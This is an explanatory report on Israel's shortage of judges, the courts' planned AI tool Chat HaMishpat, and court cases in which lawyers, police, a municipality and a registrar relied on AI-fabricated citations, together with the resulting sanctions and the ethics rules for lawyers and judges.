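# Chat HaMishpat: the AI tool for Israel's judges and their legal assistants

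## Israel's courts and their shortage of judges

In May 2026 Israel's court system prepared to give its judges and their legal assistants, 1,650 people, an AI tool called Chat HaMishpat (roughly "the law chat") within a month. The tool was meant to ease heavy caseloads. By then, the country had gone about sixteen months without a broad round of judicial appointments.

### Who does what in the courts

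Israel's general courts have three levels. Most cases begin in a magistrates' court, which hears smaller civil claims and less serious criminal charges. Family, juvenile, traffic and small claims courts are at the same level. The district courts try larger civil claims and more serious crimes, and hear appeals from the magistrates' courts. The Supreme Court in Jerusalem hears appeals from the district courts. Its justices also sit as the High Court of Justice, where they rule on petitions that people bring directly against the government and other public bodies. Labour courts operate in parallel with these three levels, and military and religious courts are separate from them.

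Israel has no juries, so judges find the facts as well as apply the law. They must write out their reasons for both, so much of their work is reading files and drafting. Registrars are judicial officers below the judges who decide certain matters, including some small claims. Legal assistants are lawyers on a judge's staff who research the law, summarise files and help to draft, but do not decide any matters. Law students in Reichman University's *Judicial Assistance Practicum* join the staff in judges' chambers one day a week for a full legal year, taking part in legal research, hearings and the daily handling of open cases.

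The Courts Administration manages the court system, including its staff, budget and computer systems. Its main computer system is Net HaMishpat, the electronic case management system in which the courts store filings and decisions. In *From a Panacea to a Panopticon*, the legal scholars Reichman, Sagy and Balaban used documents and interviews to trace the system's history from the early 1990s. They criticize earlier scholarship for studying how technology affects judges' decisions or efficiency while largely ignoring how it affects the management of judges. They describe Net HaMishpat as a filing system that also became a tool for regulating the people who use it.

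Israeli judges were already used to software when the new tool was introduced. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states whose court statistics also cover Israel, gave the country 6.4 out of 10 for its use of information technology in the courts in 2022, well above the median of the countries compared. One stated goal of Israel's strategy, a rather conservative one, was that reading an electronic file should feel much the same as reading a paper one.

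### How heavy the caseload is

According to *Unparalleled in the Western World* (2026), based on internal figures that the Israeli news site Walla obtained in June 2026, the courts had about 1.1 million open cases, or roughly one for every nine people in the country. About 140,000 of them were more than three years old, and 17,600 were more than five. Tel Aviv had the most open cases, and dozens of judges' posts were vacant.

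Israel also has few judges. The Council of Europe counted 8.3 professional judges per 100,000 inhabitants in 2022, against a median of 17.6. That is about 800 judges for a population of 9.66 million. If the number has not changed much since, legal assistants must make up a large part of the 1,650 people who were to get the tool. Israel also had fewer other court staff than the median, about 47 per 100,000 against 58, but it had 785 lawyers per 100,000, five times the median. The business daily Globes put this contrast in the headline of a fact-check, *Israel Is Full of Lawyers. How Come It Has Almost No Judges?* (2026).

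Funding explains less of the shortage of judges than one might expect. Israel spent €84.50 per inhabitant on its judicial system in 2022, which was above the median, but its spending as a share of national income, 0.19%, was below the median.

By a rough estimate, Israel has over 1,000 cases a year for every judge. Between 2012 and 2022, the courts of first instance, where cases start, had between 4.1 and 5.1 civil cases a year per 100 inhabitants, and about as many criminal ones. The country has 8.3 judges per 100,000 inhabitants, including those who sit only on appeals. The actual load per judge is lower because registrars take some of the cases. Menachem Mizrahi, then president of the magistrates' courts in the Central District, described a similar load in his own courts. "We manage 1,500 cases in parallel," he told the Globes reporter Nitzan Shafir (2026), in *There Are Cases I Put Aside*.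 He presumably meant 1,500 for each judge, since a whole district would have far more.

Do cases therefore take unusually long? Less clearly than the backlog suggests. The usual yardstick is disposition time, which estimates how long the courts would need to clear their open cases at their current pace:

disposition time = (cases pending at the end of the year ÷ cases resolved during the year) × 365

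If a court resolves 1,000 cases in a year and ends the year with 500 open, its disposition time is about 183 days. The Council of Europe's figures for 2022 are as follows, in days, with the median of the compared countries in brackets.

| Kind of case | First instance | Second instance | Highest instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 308 (239) | 141 (200) | 188 (152) |
| Criminal | 106 (133) | 27 (110) | 42 (101) |
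| Administrative | 128 (292) | not applicable | 157 (234) |

Israel was slower than the median in civil cases at first instance and in the highest court, but faster everywhere else, often by a wide margin. Even the 308 days were an improvement on 340 in 2012. This is remarkable with half the usual number of judges, and is consistent with the Globes fact-check's conclusion that Israel's judges work efficiently. Globes also raised concerns about how this pace affects the quality of their work.

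The table may understate the courts' current delays for two reasons. First, disposition time is calculated from totals rather than the ages of individual cases, so a court that quickly closes thousands of simple cases can have a good figure while its hard cases stay open for years. The figure could easily fail to reflect the 140,000 cases older than three years. Second, the data are from 2022, before the dispute over appointments had begun to affect the courts. Even that year, the courts resolved only 97 civil cases at first instance for every 100 they received, so the civil backlog was already growing slowly.

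The two sets of numbers are also hard to reconcile. The 2022 rates imply roughly half a million open cases at first instance, about half of the 1.1 million that Walla reported four years later. Either the backlog has doubled or, more likely, Walla's figures include types of cases that the European comparison leaves out. The 1.1 million is therefore best read as a rough indication of scale.

### Where the delay comes from

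Saving judges' time may not be enough to shorten the queue, because the shortage of judges is not the only cause of delay, according to Netael Bandel (2026) in *Investigations Drag On for Years, Trials Last More Than a Decade*. The article, published on the news site ynet in November 2026, argued that delays in criminal cases begin while state prosecutors are still weighing the evidence, before any judge has seen the file, and that the lack of professional management in the courts then makes them worse. In one of the cases it described, a former mayor of Hadera received a trivial penalty and no conviction after nine years.

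Judges' own habits also add to the delays. The ombudsman who handles complaints against judges found that 80% of the justified complaints in 2025 concerned drawn-out proceedings, according to Ynetnews' *'Sick Evil'*. The ombudsman used the phrase "sick evil" for judges' readiness to agree to postpone hearings. Overloaded judges have good reason to agree, so the shortage is partly responsible for this too. Chat HaMishpat could shorten the wait for a decision by speeding up reading and drafting once the judge has the file, but it could do little about a prosecutor who takes three years to file charges or a hearing that the parties keep postponing.

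### The freeze on appointments

A nine-member Judicial Selection Committee of politicians, Supreme Court justices and representatives of the bar chooses Israel's judges. The justice minister, who has been Yariv Levin since the end of 2022, chairs the committee and sets its meeting dates. The committee appoints lower-court judges by majority vote, but a Supreme Court appointment requires seven of the nine votes, so in practice neither the politicians nor the justices can fill a seat there alone.

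The trouble started at the Supreme Court, where Levin, in four years as minister, did not agree with the court's successive heads on a single new justice. According to Tova Tzimuki's *The Crisis That Affects Us All* (2026), the justices on the committee vetoed Levin's two candidates, the legal scholars Rafi Biton and Aviad Bakshi, and Levin then decided to leave the seats of three retired justices empty. In January 2025, after the High Court had ordered Levin to hold a vote, the committee elected Yitzhak Amit president of the Supreme Court. Levin refused to recognise Amit in the post and stopped holding working meetings with him.

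The lower courts had fared better until then. The committee chose about 200 judges and registrars between February 2024 and January 2025. It then made no broad round of appointments for about a year and a half, because Levin would not convene it.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Seventy-nine judicial appointees to be sworn in after lengthy selection freeze*, Levin argued that the committee should meet only once there was broad agreement on the candidates, because forcing appointments through without consensus would deepen the country's divisions over its judiciary. On 31 May 2026, the same month as the news about Chat HaMishpat, the High Court ruled unanimously that a disagreement does not entitle a minister to leave the committee idle indefinitely. The court said the shortage of judges had seriously damaged law enforcement and service to the public, and it ordered Levin to take the steps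 needed to fill the vacancies in the district courts, starting with Beersheba and Haifa. Levin had also argued that there was no longer time to complete permanent appointments before the coming election, but the justices replied that he had caused the time pressure himself. Levin called the decision unlawful and accused the court of seizing powers that belong to the minister.

Levin's position has some merit, at least for the Supreme Court, where the seven-vote rule exists to force agreement. The High Court accepted this and did not order him to fill those seats. His argument is much weaker for traffic or family judges, whose appointment needs only a majority and whose absence affects people with no stake in the dispute.

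On 25 June Levin announced three meetings of the committee to appoint traffic, family and juvenile judges. Tzimuki (2026), in *Levin Will Convene the Judicial Selection Committee*, pointed out that the High Court had asked for district judges instead. The plan would enlarge the traffic courts by 24%, the family courts by about 15% and the juvenile courts by about 26%. When the committee met on 28 June, it also promoted six people to the district courts, including Mizrahi.

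Israel National News' *After deadlock* (2026) reported that the meeting produced about 70 new judges. The Jerusalem Post reported 53 permanent appointments and 15 temporary assignments of serving judges to district courts, a total of 68. On 1 July the committee chose another 26 judges and registrars. These 26 and the 53 permanent appointees, 79 in all, took the oath at the President's Residence in Jerusalem on 15 September 2026, with Levin and Amit present. Of the 79, 62 were judges and 17 were senior registrars. Six of the judges went to district courts, 44 to magistrates', family and juvenile courts, and 12 to traffic courts.

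These were large reinforcements for the courts that got them, but small nationally. Even if all 62 judges had been newcomers, they would have added about 0.6 judges per 100,000 people to a system more than nine per 100,000 short of the median, and some of them, like Mizrahi, were already judges. Shafir reported that the magistrates' and district courts of Tel Aviv and the Central District got none of the summer's appointments, although Tel Aviv had the most open cases. *How Far Have We Come under Yariv Levin at the Justice Ministry?* (2026), a Globes fact-check of Levin's record, concluded in late September that the number of judges had suffered and that cases were piling up, though public trust in the justice system had risen.

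The Supreme Court still had only 11 of its 15 justices in September. By November, according to Tzimuki, an ordinary civil case opened there would get a hearing in June 2028, and the court was hearing some criminal appeals when the prisoners had almost finished serving their sentences.

### Language models and fabricated citations

With so many vacancies, a tool that could save hours of reading and drafting is attractive, but judges also have less time to check its output.

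Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write an answer by predicting one piece of text after another. Because a language model learns what legal writing usually looks like, it can produce the name of a judgment, with a plausible date and case number, even when the judgment doesn't exist.

A fabricated citation is a judgment, statute or quotation that an AI tool invented or distorted and someone then presented as real. Invented judgments are the familiar kind, but a real statute with altered wording is harder to spot because a reader who looks it up will find that the law exists. Israeli courts have seen both kinds, and not only in lawyers' filings. Calcalist's *Court ruling under scrutiny after AI-linked legal citations found to be inaccurate* described a small claims ruling in which a senior registrar misquoted Israeli legislation,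 possibly because the registrar had drafted it with AI.

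## First plans for AI in the courts, and fabricated citations in filings

The idea of using AI in Israel's courts is some years older than Chat HaMishpat, and two successive heads of the court system disagreed about it. In 2022 Judge Yigal Marzel warned against bringing AI into the judicial system and said that courts needed "people, not machines". His successor, Judge Michael Spitzer, was more open to it. *Israel weighs incorporating AI into courts* (Bandel, 2023) reported that Spitzer had discussed an AI system for speeding up proceedings with an American professor. Spitzer said that the idea was in its infancy and ruled out replacing judicial discretion. Both men wanted judges to decide cases, but they differed over whether a machine should have any part in the work before that.

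Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, a senior fellow at the Israel Democracy Institute, had pointed to China, where "smart courts" use AI to serve a very large population. A Chinese judge who wants to rule differently from the system has to justify this in writing. Such a rule leaves the judge formally in charge but makes agreeing with the system less work, which matters a good deal to a judge with 1,500 open cases.

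Bandel's article added that Estonia had announced plans to use AI for small claims, with appeals to a human judge. This story has circulated in the press since 2019, but Estonia's justice ministry denied it in 2022, saying that it had no project for an AI judge and was only looking for ways to automate procedural steps.

While the Courts Administration was still considering its own AI system, judges were already receiving AI output in filings from lawyers, litigants and the police.

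### Two Supreme Court rulings in one week

On 23 February 2025 Justice Gila Kanfi-Steinitz dismissed a woman's petition challenging decisions that the Sharia courts, which handle family law for Muslims, had made about a divorce agreement. The woman's lawyer, a legal aid appointee, had relied on 36 judgments supposedly from the Supreme Court, some of them with quotations, according to The Jewish Press (2025). The lawyer did not disclose where the citations came from, but Kanfi-Steinitz found it highly probable that the lawyer had used an AI-based website, because the citations included nonexistent judgments, inconsistent details and invented quotations.

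Kanfi-Steinitz wrote that a lawyer who files such a document betrays duties to the client, the court, the other side and the profession. Because the client had done nothing wrong, the court still examined her case on its merits before dismissing it.

Five days later, Justice Noam Sohlberg and two colleagues ruled on a petition by a dogs' rights association to suspend a law that made it easier to put down stray dogs (Ravia and Hammer, 2025, *Israeli Supreme Court Warns of AI Hallucinations in Pleadings*). This petition also contained fabricated citations, and this time the court rejected it outright. The association also had to pay the Agriculture Ministry's legal costs, according to Ynetnews' *Supreme Court fines petitioners for relying on AI-generated fake rulings*. CTech quoted Sohlberg as fearing "a phenomenon, or a troubling wave". He said the court had been patient because the problem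 was new, but that from then on it would treat everyone as forewarned.

### The police brief in Hadera

The police made the same mistake in a dispute over a phone, probably also in 2025. Investigators, including officers from the anti-corruption unit Lahav 433, had taken a suspect's phone, and he at first agreed to let them keep it until 2026. Ynetnews' *Judge slams police for using fake ChatGPT legal citations in court case* reported that two months later he asked for it back, because his shop had been robbed and he could not get into its security system without it. The police agreed, then changed their minds, and his lawyer, Tamir Kalderon, applied to the Hadera Magistrates' Court.

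The police opposed the application in writing and cited two legal provisions. Kalderon could not find either in Israel's legislation, and told Judge Ehud Kaplan at the hearing that he suspected ChatGPT had written the response. The police representative withdrew the response and conceded that the quotations were wrong, but insisted that whoever wrote them had acted in good faith. Kaplan noted that a Google search for the wording of one provision returned nothing.

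Israel National News reported that the representative had admitted using AI, but in the words it quoted, the representative admitted only an error. Kaplan concluded that AI had created the law. This is very likely right, since a person who misremembers a statute usually produces something close to a real one. Kaplan wrote that the police had disgraced themselves, and that if they knew of the mistake, they should have told the court before the hearing.

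He ordered the suspect to hand over an empty phone. The police would copy the suspect's data onto it and keep the original phone. Neither outlet mentioned a fine.

### Ramat Gan and the circular that did not exist

In Hadera a lawyer caught the error in time. The next case, *Cohen v. Ramat Gan Municipality*, which the Supreme Court of Israel decided in 2026, began with an official letter to a parent, who would normally have had no reason to doubt it. The case concerned school transport for a boy in special education who spent eight of every fourteen days with his mother and six with his father. In 2023 the father moved to a flat six or seven kilometres from the school and asked the municipality to transport his son from there too. The municipality agreed at first, then told him the boy was not entitled to it because the mother had custody.

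The father tried again through a lawyer in April 2025. This time the municipality gave detailed reasons for its refusal. It cited a circular by the director general of the Education Ministry, with a number, a date, a title that fitted the case perfectly and quotations from three sections. It also cited three court rulings.

The father's lawyer could not find the circular and asked the ministry for it. The ministry replied that it knew of no such circular and that a different procedure governed the matter. The lawyer did not find the quotations in that procedure either and asked the municipality to explain, but it did not reply.

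The father then went to the Tel Aviv District Court, where the parties settled in July 2025. His son would get transport from the father's address as long as he did not need it from his mother's. Only the legal costs remained in dispute. The municipality argued that it should not have to pay any, and quoted a 1993 Supreme Court judgment that did not exist either. The District Court refused to award the father costs, and he appealed.

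In December 2025 Sohlberg asked the municipality to respond specifically to the claim that it had misused AI. In its response, the municipality cited a real judgment from 2012, but it gave the wrong date, and the judgment did not contain the statement attributed to it.

Sohlberg looked up the citations himself. Some of the rulings were real but irrelevant. For example, the municipality attributed to one of them a finding about "centres of life" and "third parties". Only someone who read the judgment could have noticed that neither term appears in it.

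The municipality argued that any mistake was purely technical, because its refusal had a sound legal basis, and that interns had helped with the documents. Sohlberg replied that the lawyer who signs a document is responsible for it, whether an intern or a machine wrote it.

On 22 March 2026 the court allowed the appeal and ordered the municipality to pay 30,000 shekels in costs, about $9,600. (Some commentators give 23 March, but the judgment itself bears the earlier date.) The Supreme Court of Israel gave several reasons for the high amount:

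- The duty to check AI output was no longer new. The court had stated it explicitly a year earlier, so the municipality knew or should have known that it was breaking it.
- The municipality had repeated the error three or four times, even after the father had pointed it out.
- A public authority owes the people it deals with more fairness than one private litigant owes another.

Sohlberg considered the original letter worse than the false citations in court. In a lawsuit, the other side's lawyer will probably notice an invented source, and if not, the judge may. Someone who receives an official letter at home has neither safeguard. Most people would accept the refusal without learning that it was wrong, and those with the least knowledge and money would be the least likely to challenge it. An authority that is so unlikely to be caught has little reason to be careful. Sohlberg thought this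 justified a strict response when a case did come to light.

This argument depends on the court being a reliable second check, so it is less reassuring when the misquotation is in the court's own ruling, as in the senior registrar's small claims case.

The Supreme Court of Israel reasoned that as long as AI systems sometimes invent things, an authority may not base a decision entirely or almost entirely on their output without any control. Sohlberg also thought that a duty to tell people that AI had helped to decide their case might make sense in future, at least where the effect on them is large. But he wrote that Israeli law did not yet contain such a requirement and that he was not imposing one, so law.co.il's *Israeli Supreme Court Imposes Duties on Organizations Using AI* (2026) goes too far in listing transparency among the new duties that the decision imposed.

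In her concurring opinion, Kanfi-Steinitz doubted that human control would be enough. She distinguished between an official who gets help from AI and one who in effect hands it the decision. Handing over the decision may be unlawful, because an authority cannot delegate its powers without permission. Putting a person between the AI and the final decision does not necessarily solve this. She cited research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and on the tendency to reject a machine's advice for no good reason. A supervisor without the necessary knowledge or means often cannot find the machine's errors, and may make a good output worse.

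She therefore wanted more than a formal sign-off. Depending on the decision, a system's users might need to know its weaknesses, have the competence and authority to reject its recommendations, and keep comparing its output with similar human decisions. Before introducing a system, an authority should examine whether the decision suits AI at all and whether the particular model is reliable enough. Her comments were not binding and concerned public administration rather than judges, but they provide useful questions to ask about any tool for officials with too little time.

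### How the sanctions changed

The Ramat Gan award was far above what the courts had ordered before. *Israeli Supreme Court Steps Up Sanctions for Unchecked Use of AI Products*, an overview by the Israeli law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande, traced the amounts through 2025. In May the Supreme Court made a litigant pay personally for the first time, but set the sum at only 500 shekels because the litigant had no lawyer. Over the year, lower courts ordered lawyers to pay the state treasury between 1,000 and 8,000 shekels. In late December the president of the Supreme Court ordered another unrepresented litigant, who had cited non-existent legal provisions, to pay 5,000 shekels.

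In one case, the main penalty was dismissal rather than a payment. An association had applied to bring a $1 billion class action over long waits for mental health services against Israel's health funds, which insure residents and provide their medical care. Ynetnews' *Judge dismisses class action lawsuit after attorney cites fake AI-generated precedents* reports that Judge Ilan Daphni of the Tel Aviv District Court dismissed the application and found the association's lawyer unfit to conduct the case. The lawyer also had to pay $1,320 to one of the funds and the same amount to the treasury. *Israeli Supreme Court Punishes Municipality's Reckless Use of AI* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) appears to refer to the same ruling, which it dates to May 2025.

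The lawyer said in defence that the false references came from a recognised legal database, and that it had not been obvious that such a source could contain errors. Barnea Jaffa Lande warned that AI search tools built on legal databases still need careful checking. Using a professional product therefore does not excuse a lawyer from checking the references, though a busy lawyer would understandably trust it more than ChatGPT.

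A second class action failed in August 2026. A former customer of the insurer AIG had claimed about 110 million shekels, alleging that callers waited too long for an operator. He withdrew the claim on the court's recommendation after it emerged that some of the documents his representative had filed cited invented rulings, as NEWSru.co.il's *Businessman Who Tried to Win 110 Million Shekels from AIG Will Pay for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reported. Judge Hadas Ovadia ordered the client to pay AIG 20,000 shekels in costs. She decided, "not without hesitation", against making the representative pay the treasury as well.

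In a case reported on 2 December 2026, Judge Yosef Rahamim of the Tel Aviv labour court ordered a lawyer to pay 5,000 shekels for citing eight non-existent rulings in closing arguments about an employee's social rights. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Court Orders Lawyer to Pay 5,000 Shekels for Precedents Invented by AI* (2026), the lawyer apologised and blamed a heavy workload and an office employee who had prepared the references. The judge answered that an apology could reduce the sum but not remove it, and that an overloaded lawyer could have asked for more time. He thought it possible, but not certain, that AI had produced the citations.

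| Date | Who filed the material | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Lawyer in the divorce case | No sanction |
| February 2025 | Dogs' rights association | Payment of the ministry's costs |
| May 2025 | Litigant without a lawyer, Supreme Court | 500 shekels |
| Probably May 2025 | Lawyer in the health funds case | $1,320 to a fund and $1,320 to the treasury; application dismissed |
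| December 2025 | Litigant without a lawyer, Supreme Court | 5,000 shekels to the treasury |
| March 2026 | Ramat Gan municipality | 30,000 shekels in costs |
| August 2026 | Representative in the AIG case | 20,000 shekels in costs from the client |
| December 2026 | Lawyer in the labour court | 5,000 shekels to the treasury |

Fines in small cases were still low. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an international database of such incidents, lists a fine of 250 shekels in June 2025 for a small claims litigant whose two fabricated citations came from ChatGPT and Google.

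Barnea Jaffa Lande described a steady escalation, which is fair for the Supreme Court but less clearly true across all courts. The 30,000 shekels came from a public body that had repeated its error for months, and the 20,000 went to an opponent who had been defending a large claim for over a year. Payments to an opponent are partly compensation, whereas payments to the treasury are purely a penalty. The lawyer in the labour court paid 5,000 shekels, well within the range for lawyers in 2025. By late 2026 judges had become less willing to excuse fabricated citations, but individual lawyers did not necessarily pay more for them.

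### Filings without invented sources

AI-written filings can burden a court even when they contain no invented precedents. In November 2026 Judge Oded Maor of the Tel Aviv District Court dismissed an appeal by a Russian asylum seeker who knew neither Hebrew nor English and had used ChatGPT to write and translate her documents. She had disclosed this and asked the court not to hold wording or translation mistakes against her. NEWSru.co.il's *Citing ChatGPT Does Not Remove Responsibility* (2026) reported that Maor found no invented precedents, but that the text was incoherent and partly inaccurate, and he had to reconstruct some of the facts from the attachments. He dismissed the appeal on its merits, partly because the record of her asylum interview showed that she had not suffered persecution.

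Maor wrote that he was seeing more and more unrepresented litigants attach such disclaimers. He accepted that people may use AI to draft and translate, provided they understand the result and check it. In his view, a disclaimer only warns of the harm without preventing it. The other side and the court then have to check the text, and a judge who organizes one party's arguments may start to look like that party's representative. He advised people in her position to turn to state legal aid or a legal clinic. This is sensible advice, but the problem will persist because a chatbot may be the only help available to someone who cannot get a lawyer and does not know the language.

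The Kfar Saba Magistrates' Court faced a similar problem in a claim against a local council. The plaintiffs used AI to draft the claim, confused administrative and civil law, and filed it twice in the wrong court. The council had to respond twice, and two judges spent time on a case that neither could hear. The court ordered the plaintiffs to pay 3,000 shekels. It welcomed AI's potential to make justice more accessible, but warned that careless use of it in a third attempt could lead to an order for costs. By making drafting easier for litigants, AI can add to the caseload that the courts hoped to reduce with it.

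### The Bar's rules on AI agents

On 17 September 2026 the national ethics committee of the Israel Bar Association published an updated opinion for the country's roughly 100,000 lawyers. Concern had by then extended beyond chatbots that answer one question at a time, and the committee addressed AI agents, which can plan a series of steps, choose tools and deal with other computer systems without human intervention. The committee warned that the more autonomous a system is, the greater the ethical and professional risks.

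Dobrovitsky (2026) writes in *You May Not Let AI Agents Run Your Case* that lawyers may not let an AI agent make important decisions about a client's case in their place or give independent legal advice. The agent also needs sufficient human supervision and approval to file court documents, serve binding documents, or act for a client towards a court or anyone else. Handling confidential information also requires close supervision.

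Lawyers may use agents for limited, documented and reversible technical tasks if a person has already made the underlying decision and set clear parameters, and continues to supervise. A lawyer who has decided which documents matter could presumably let an agent sort them, but not let it decide whether to sue. An autonomous component does not rule a product out, but the lawyer must look carefully at what the product can do, whether that suits the purpose of the representation, and how much supervision actually takes place. NEWSru.co.il added that lawyers remain personally and directly responsible for all professional work that they, or others on their behalf, do with AI.

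The opinion therefore allows lawyers to draft with AI, but much depends on what counts as sufficient supervision. A lawyer who approves a document without opening the judgments it cites has supervised it in form only, the weakness Kanfi-Steinitz had described six months earlier. The committee's rules apply to lawyers, while judges and court staff have had a separate code since March 2026.

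## A ruling with misquoted statutes, and the judges' code on AI

On 12 January 2026, two months before the Courts Administration published that code, Senior Registrar Michael Shempel of the Tel Aviv small claims court ruled on a dispute about marketing emails, *Ashir v. Mem Group*. Calcalist later revealed that the ruling misquoted legislation. Anyone can check the errors, because both the ruling and the statute are public.

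### A dispute over eight emails

The plaintiff, a lawyer named Maor Ashir, received eight emails between February 2023 and April 2025 promoting Broadcast, a platform businesses use to send marketing messages. He said he had never agreed to receive them and had unsubscribed the day after the first, and he produced a screenshot of the confirmation. He sued the company that runs Broadcast and three of its shareholders and directors for 10,000 shekels under section 30A of the Communications Law, known as the spam law. By the time of the ruling, only the chief executive, Ran Cohen, was still a defendant.

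Cohen answered that Ashir had registered with Broadcast himself, in the name of his law firm, and could not have done so without accepting marketing messages. But Cohen had no record of Ashir's consent and said only that this was how the system worked. Shempel heard both men on 11 January and ruled the next day. He held Cohen personally liable and ordered him to pay 7,000 shekels, made up of 750 for each email and 1,000 in costs.

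### What the registrar quoted and what the law provides

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, rewrote Section 30A in the *Communications Law (Amendment No. 40)* (2008). The section takes up four pages of Israel's official law gazette. The table compares five of Shempel's quotations with the amendment's text.

| Part of section 30A | Shempel's quotation | The 2008 text |
|---|---|---|
| (a), "advertisement" | A commercial message meant "directly or indirectly" to encourage a purchase or other spending | The same, without "directly or indirectly" |
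| (a), "advertiser" | Anyone named as the address for replies, or whose business the advertisement may help | Anyone named as the contact for buying the product, whose business or aims the advertisement may promote, or who markets the product for someone else |
| (b) | Advertisers may approach people for their consent in a manner that the minister sets | Advertisers may approach a business once to ask for its consent |
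| (d) | Advertisements must carry the word "advertisement" and the sender's details | People may refuse further advertisements at any time |
| (e) | People may refuse further advertisements at any time, and the sender must stop within three business days | Advertisements must carry the word "advertisement", the sender's details and a way to refuse |

The Knesset has amended the section since 2008, but Calcalist compared the ruling with the law in 2026 and found errors in the definition of an advertisement and in subsections (b) and (e). The ruling includes most of the details that an advertisement must carry, although Calcalist suggested that Shempel had left them out. They appear in invented wording and under the wrong letter, because subsections (d) and (e) are in effect swapped.

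Some of these errors hardly matter. The words "directly or indirectly" are not in the statute, but they match how Shempel understood the case law, since he also cited a 2017 Supreme Court judgment for the rule that even indirect encouragement to do business counts as advertising. The power invented for the minister did not affect the result, because nobody claimed that the eight emails were requests for consent.

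The quotation from subsection (e) was more important. Shempel set it out in three numbered paragraphs, then held that the emails sent after Ashir had unsubscribed were a separate breach, reasoning that the law required the sender to stop within three business days. The 2008 text contains no such deadline. It lets people refuse at any time and gives the sender no grace period.

The courts' spokesperson told Calcalist that the inaccuracies in the quotations were regrettable but did not affect the outcome. The spokesperson was right about who should have won, because Cohen had to prove that Ashir had consented in writing, and he could not. Two days later, in *Zorea v. Domino's Pizza*, Shempel himself wrote that it made no difference whether the plaintiff had asked to be taken off the mailing list, since the company had not proved consent. The deadline would not have helped Cohen either, because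 the next email came 20 days after Ashir unsubscribed.

The real statute would have given Shempel a better argument. It allows up to 1,000 shekels per message if the advertiser acted knowingly, and it presumes that the advertiser did. An advertiser who has already received a refusal cannot rebut this presumption.

It is harder to say whether the errors affected the amount. Shempel awarded 500 shekels per message against Domino's but 750 against Cohen, partly because some of the emails had come after Ashir unsubscribed. That was a fair consideration under the real law too, but he may have given it more weight because he believed it was a separate breach.

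### Whether AI wrote the quotations

Calcalist saw signs of careless or incorrect use of AI, but nobody has established that Shempel used it. The spokesperson's reply, as Calcalist printed it, did not mention AI.

Subsection (e) is the best evidence that AI was used. As with the police brief in Hadera, a slip of memory would hardly explain it, since the invented text runs to three numbered paragraphs. A language model could easily supply a three-day deadline, since some other anti-spam laws have deadlines, such as the American one, which gives senders ten business days.

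Even if AI produced the wording, someone other than Shempel may have used it. His summary of Ashir's arguments already places the duty to stop after a refusal under subsection (e), so the mix-up may have started in Ashir's statement of claim. Or a member of the court's staff may have prepared the draft.

In the Domino's ruling, Shempel correctly quoted the definition of an advertisement and the main ban in subsection (b). He evidently had access to the right text that week, so the faulty quotations probably came from a document or tool he used for Ashir's case rather than from his usual notes. One small deviation, in the conditions of subsection (c), appears in both rulings, which suggests that he also reused some of his own text.

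### What the judges' code requires

The code of ethics covers judges, registrars and court staff, so it presumably also covers the legal assistants who were to get Chat HaMishpat. It came out in March 2026, too late to apply to Shempel's ruling. Calcalist described three of the duties it imposes.

Judicial officers must exercise independent judgment when they use AI. This seems to allow a program to search, summarise and draft, as long as the judge makes the decision. It would rule out the merely formal sign-off that Justice Kanfi-Steinitz had warned public authorities about.

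Judges must also appropriately disclose their use of AI. Calcalist did not explain what counts as appropriate, or whether judges must inform the parties, the public or only the court's management.

The third duty, the most concrete, requires users to "verify every factual determination, quotation, reference to legislation and case law", as well as legal summaries and any other information, against authoritative sources. The wording that Calcalist quoted makes no exception for tools that the courts supply, so a judge would have to check an answer from Chat HaMishpat as carefully as one from ChatGPT.

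Calcalist's account does not mention confidentiality, approved tools or penalties. Court files contain identity numbers, medical records and details of family disputes. Providers of public chatbots may train their models on conversations, so a judge who pastes a file into one could be giving it to an outside company. A list of approved tools would be a simple safeguard. Without penalties, a judge's compliance would depend largely on conscience and the risk of embarrassment.

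It is also unclear who in a judge's chambers is responsible for a legal assistant's unchecked AI draft. If Justice Sohlberg's rule for lawyers also applies to judges, they answer for whatever they sign, including such a draft. This seems right, since only the judge has the authority to issue the ruling.

### At which step a check would have caught each error

To verify a quotation from a statute, a judge or assistant has to open the official text and compare the two. How much this finds depends on how far they go:

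1. Checking that the subsection exists would have caught nothing, because section 30A really has subsections (a), (b), (d) and (e).
2. Checking what the subsection is about would have exposed (d) and (e) at once, including the invented deadline.
3. Reading the subsection to the end would have exposed the minister's supposed power in (b), because the real text at that point is about a single approach to a business.
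4. Comparing the wording would have caught "directly or indirectly" and the rewritten definition of an advertiser.

The first step is enough to catch an invented judgment, but a judge who knows the field well might also stop there when checking a statute, because its number looks familiar.

The correct text was not hard to find. The ruling links to subsection (h) of the same section in Nevo, an Israeli legal database. It also links to a sentence in a 2024 judgment about a sender who had given only the name "Hapoel". The text of that link places the duty to identify the sender in subsection (e), though Shempel had just quoted it as subsection (d). Software may have inserted these links, or Shempel may have copied them from an earlier ruling, so they do not prove that anyone opened them. Anyone who did open them would have had a good chance of noticing the mistake.

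### What litigants can find out

Neither Ashir nor Cohen could have told from the ruling whether AI had helped to write it. A duty to disclose AI use is meant to solve this problem, but a vague duty may achieve little. If most judges use the same tool every day, readers will soon learn nothing from a standard sentence at the end of each ruling. A statement of what the AI did would be more useful, for example that it summarised the statement of claim or drafted the section on the law. The parties would then know what to check first, and the judge would need to write only a line or two.

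Anyone can read a ruling's reasons, and one could argue that they are right or wrong whoever wrote them. That argument is good for quotations from a statute, which anyone can look up, but weaker for a summary of the evidence, where only the parties know what the machine left out. law.co.il also concluded from the Ramat Gan ruling that the more professional and orderly a response looks, the more trouble people have detecting its flaws. Small claims litigants usually appear without lawyers, and few would think to check a registrar's quotation from the law.

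The code at least sets a stricter standard for judges than Israeli law set at the time for other officials, for whom Sohlberg had declined to create a duty of disclosure.

### The right to an explanation

In Tsur's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'*, an article for the broadcaster i24NEWS, the British legal expert Eden Sarid argued that administrative law entitles people to an explanation of decisions about them, and that AI is a tool without self-awareness. In Sarid's view, judges who rely on it blindly, without understanding how it works, abandon the rational justification that has characterised law since the Enlightenment and return to "a kind of digital fortune teller".

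The code already forbids blind reliance, so the objection has less force against a judge who follows the code. A judge who reads an AI draft, checks it and agrees with its reasons can defend them as the judge's own. Judges have long done this with drafts by their legal assistants. But an assistant has read the file and can explain why a sentence is there, while a language model asked the same question writes another plausible text, which may not describe how it produced the first one.

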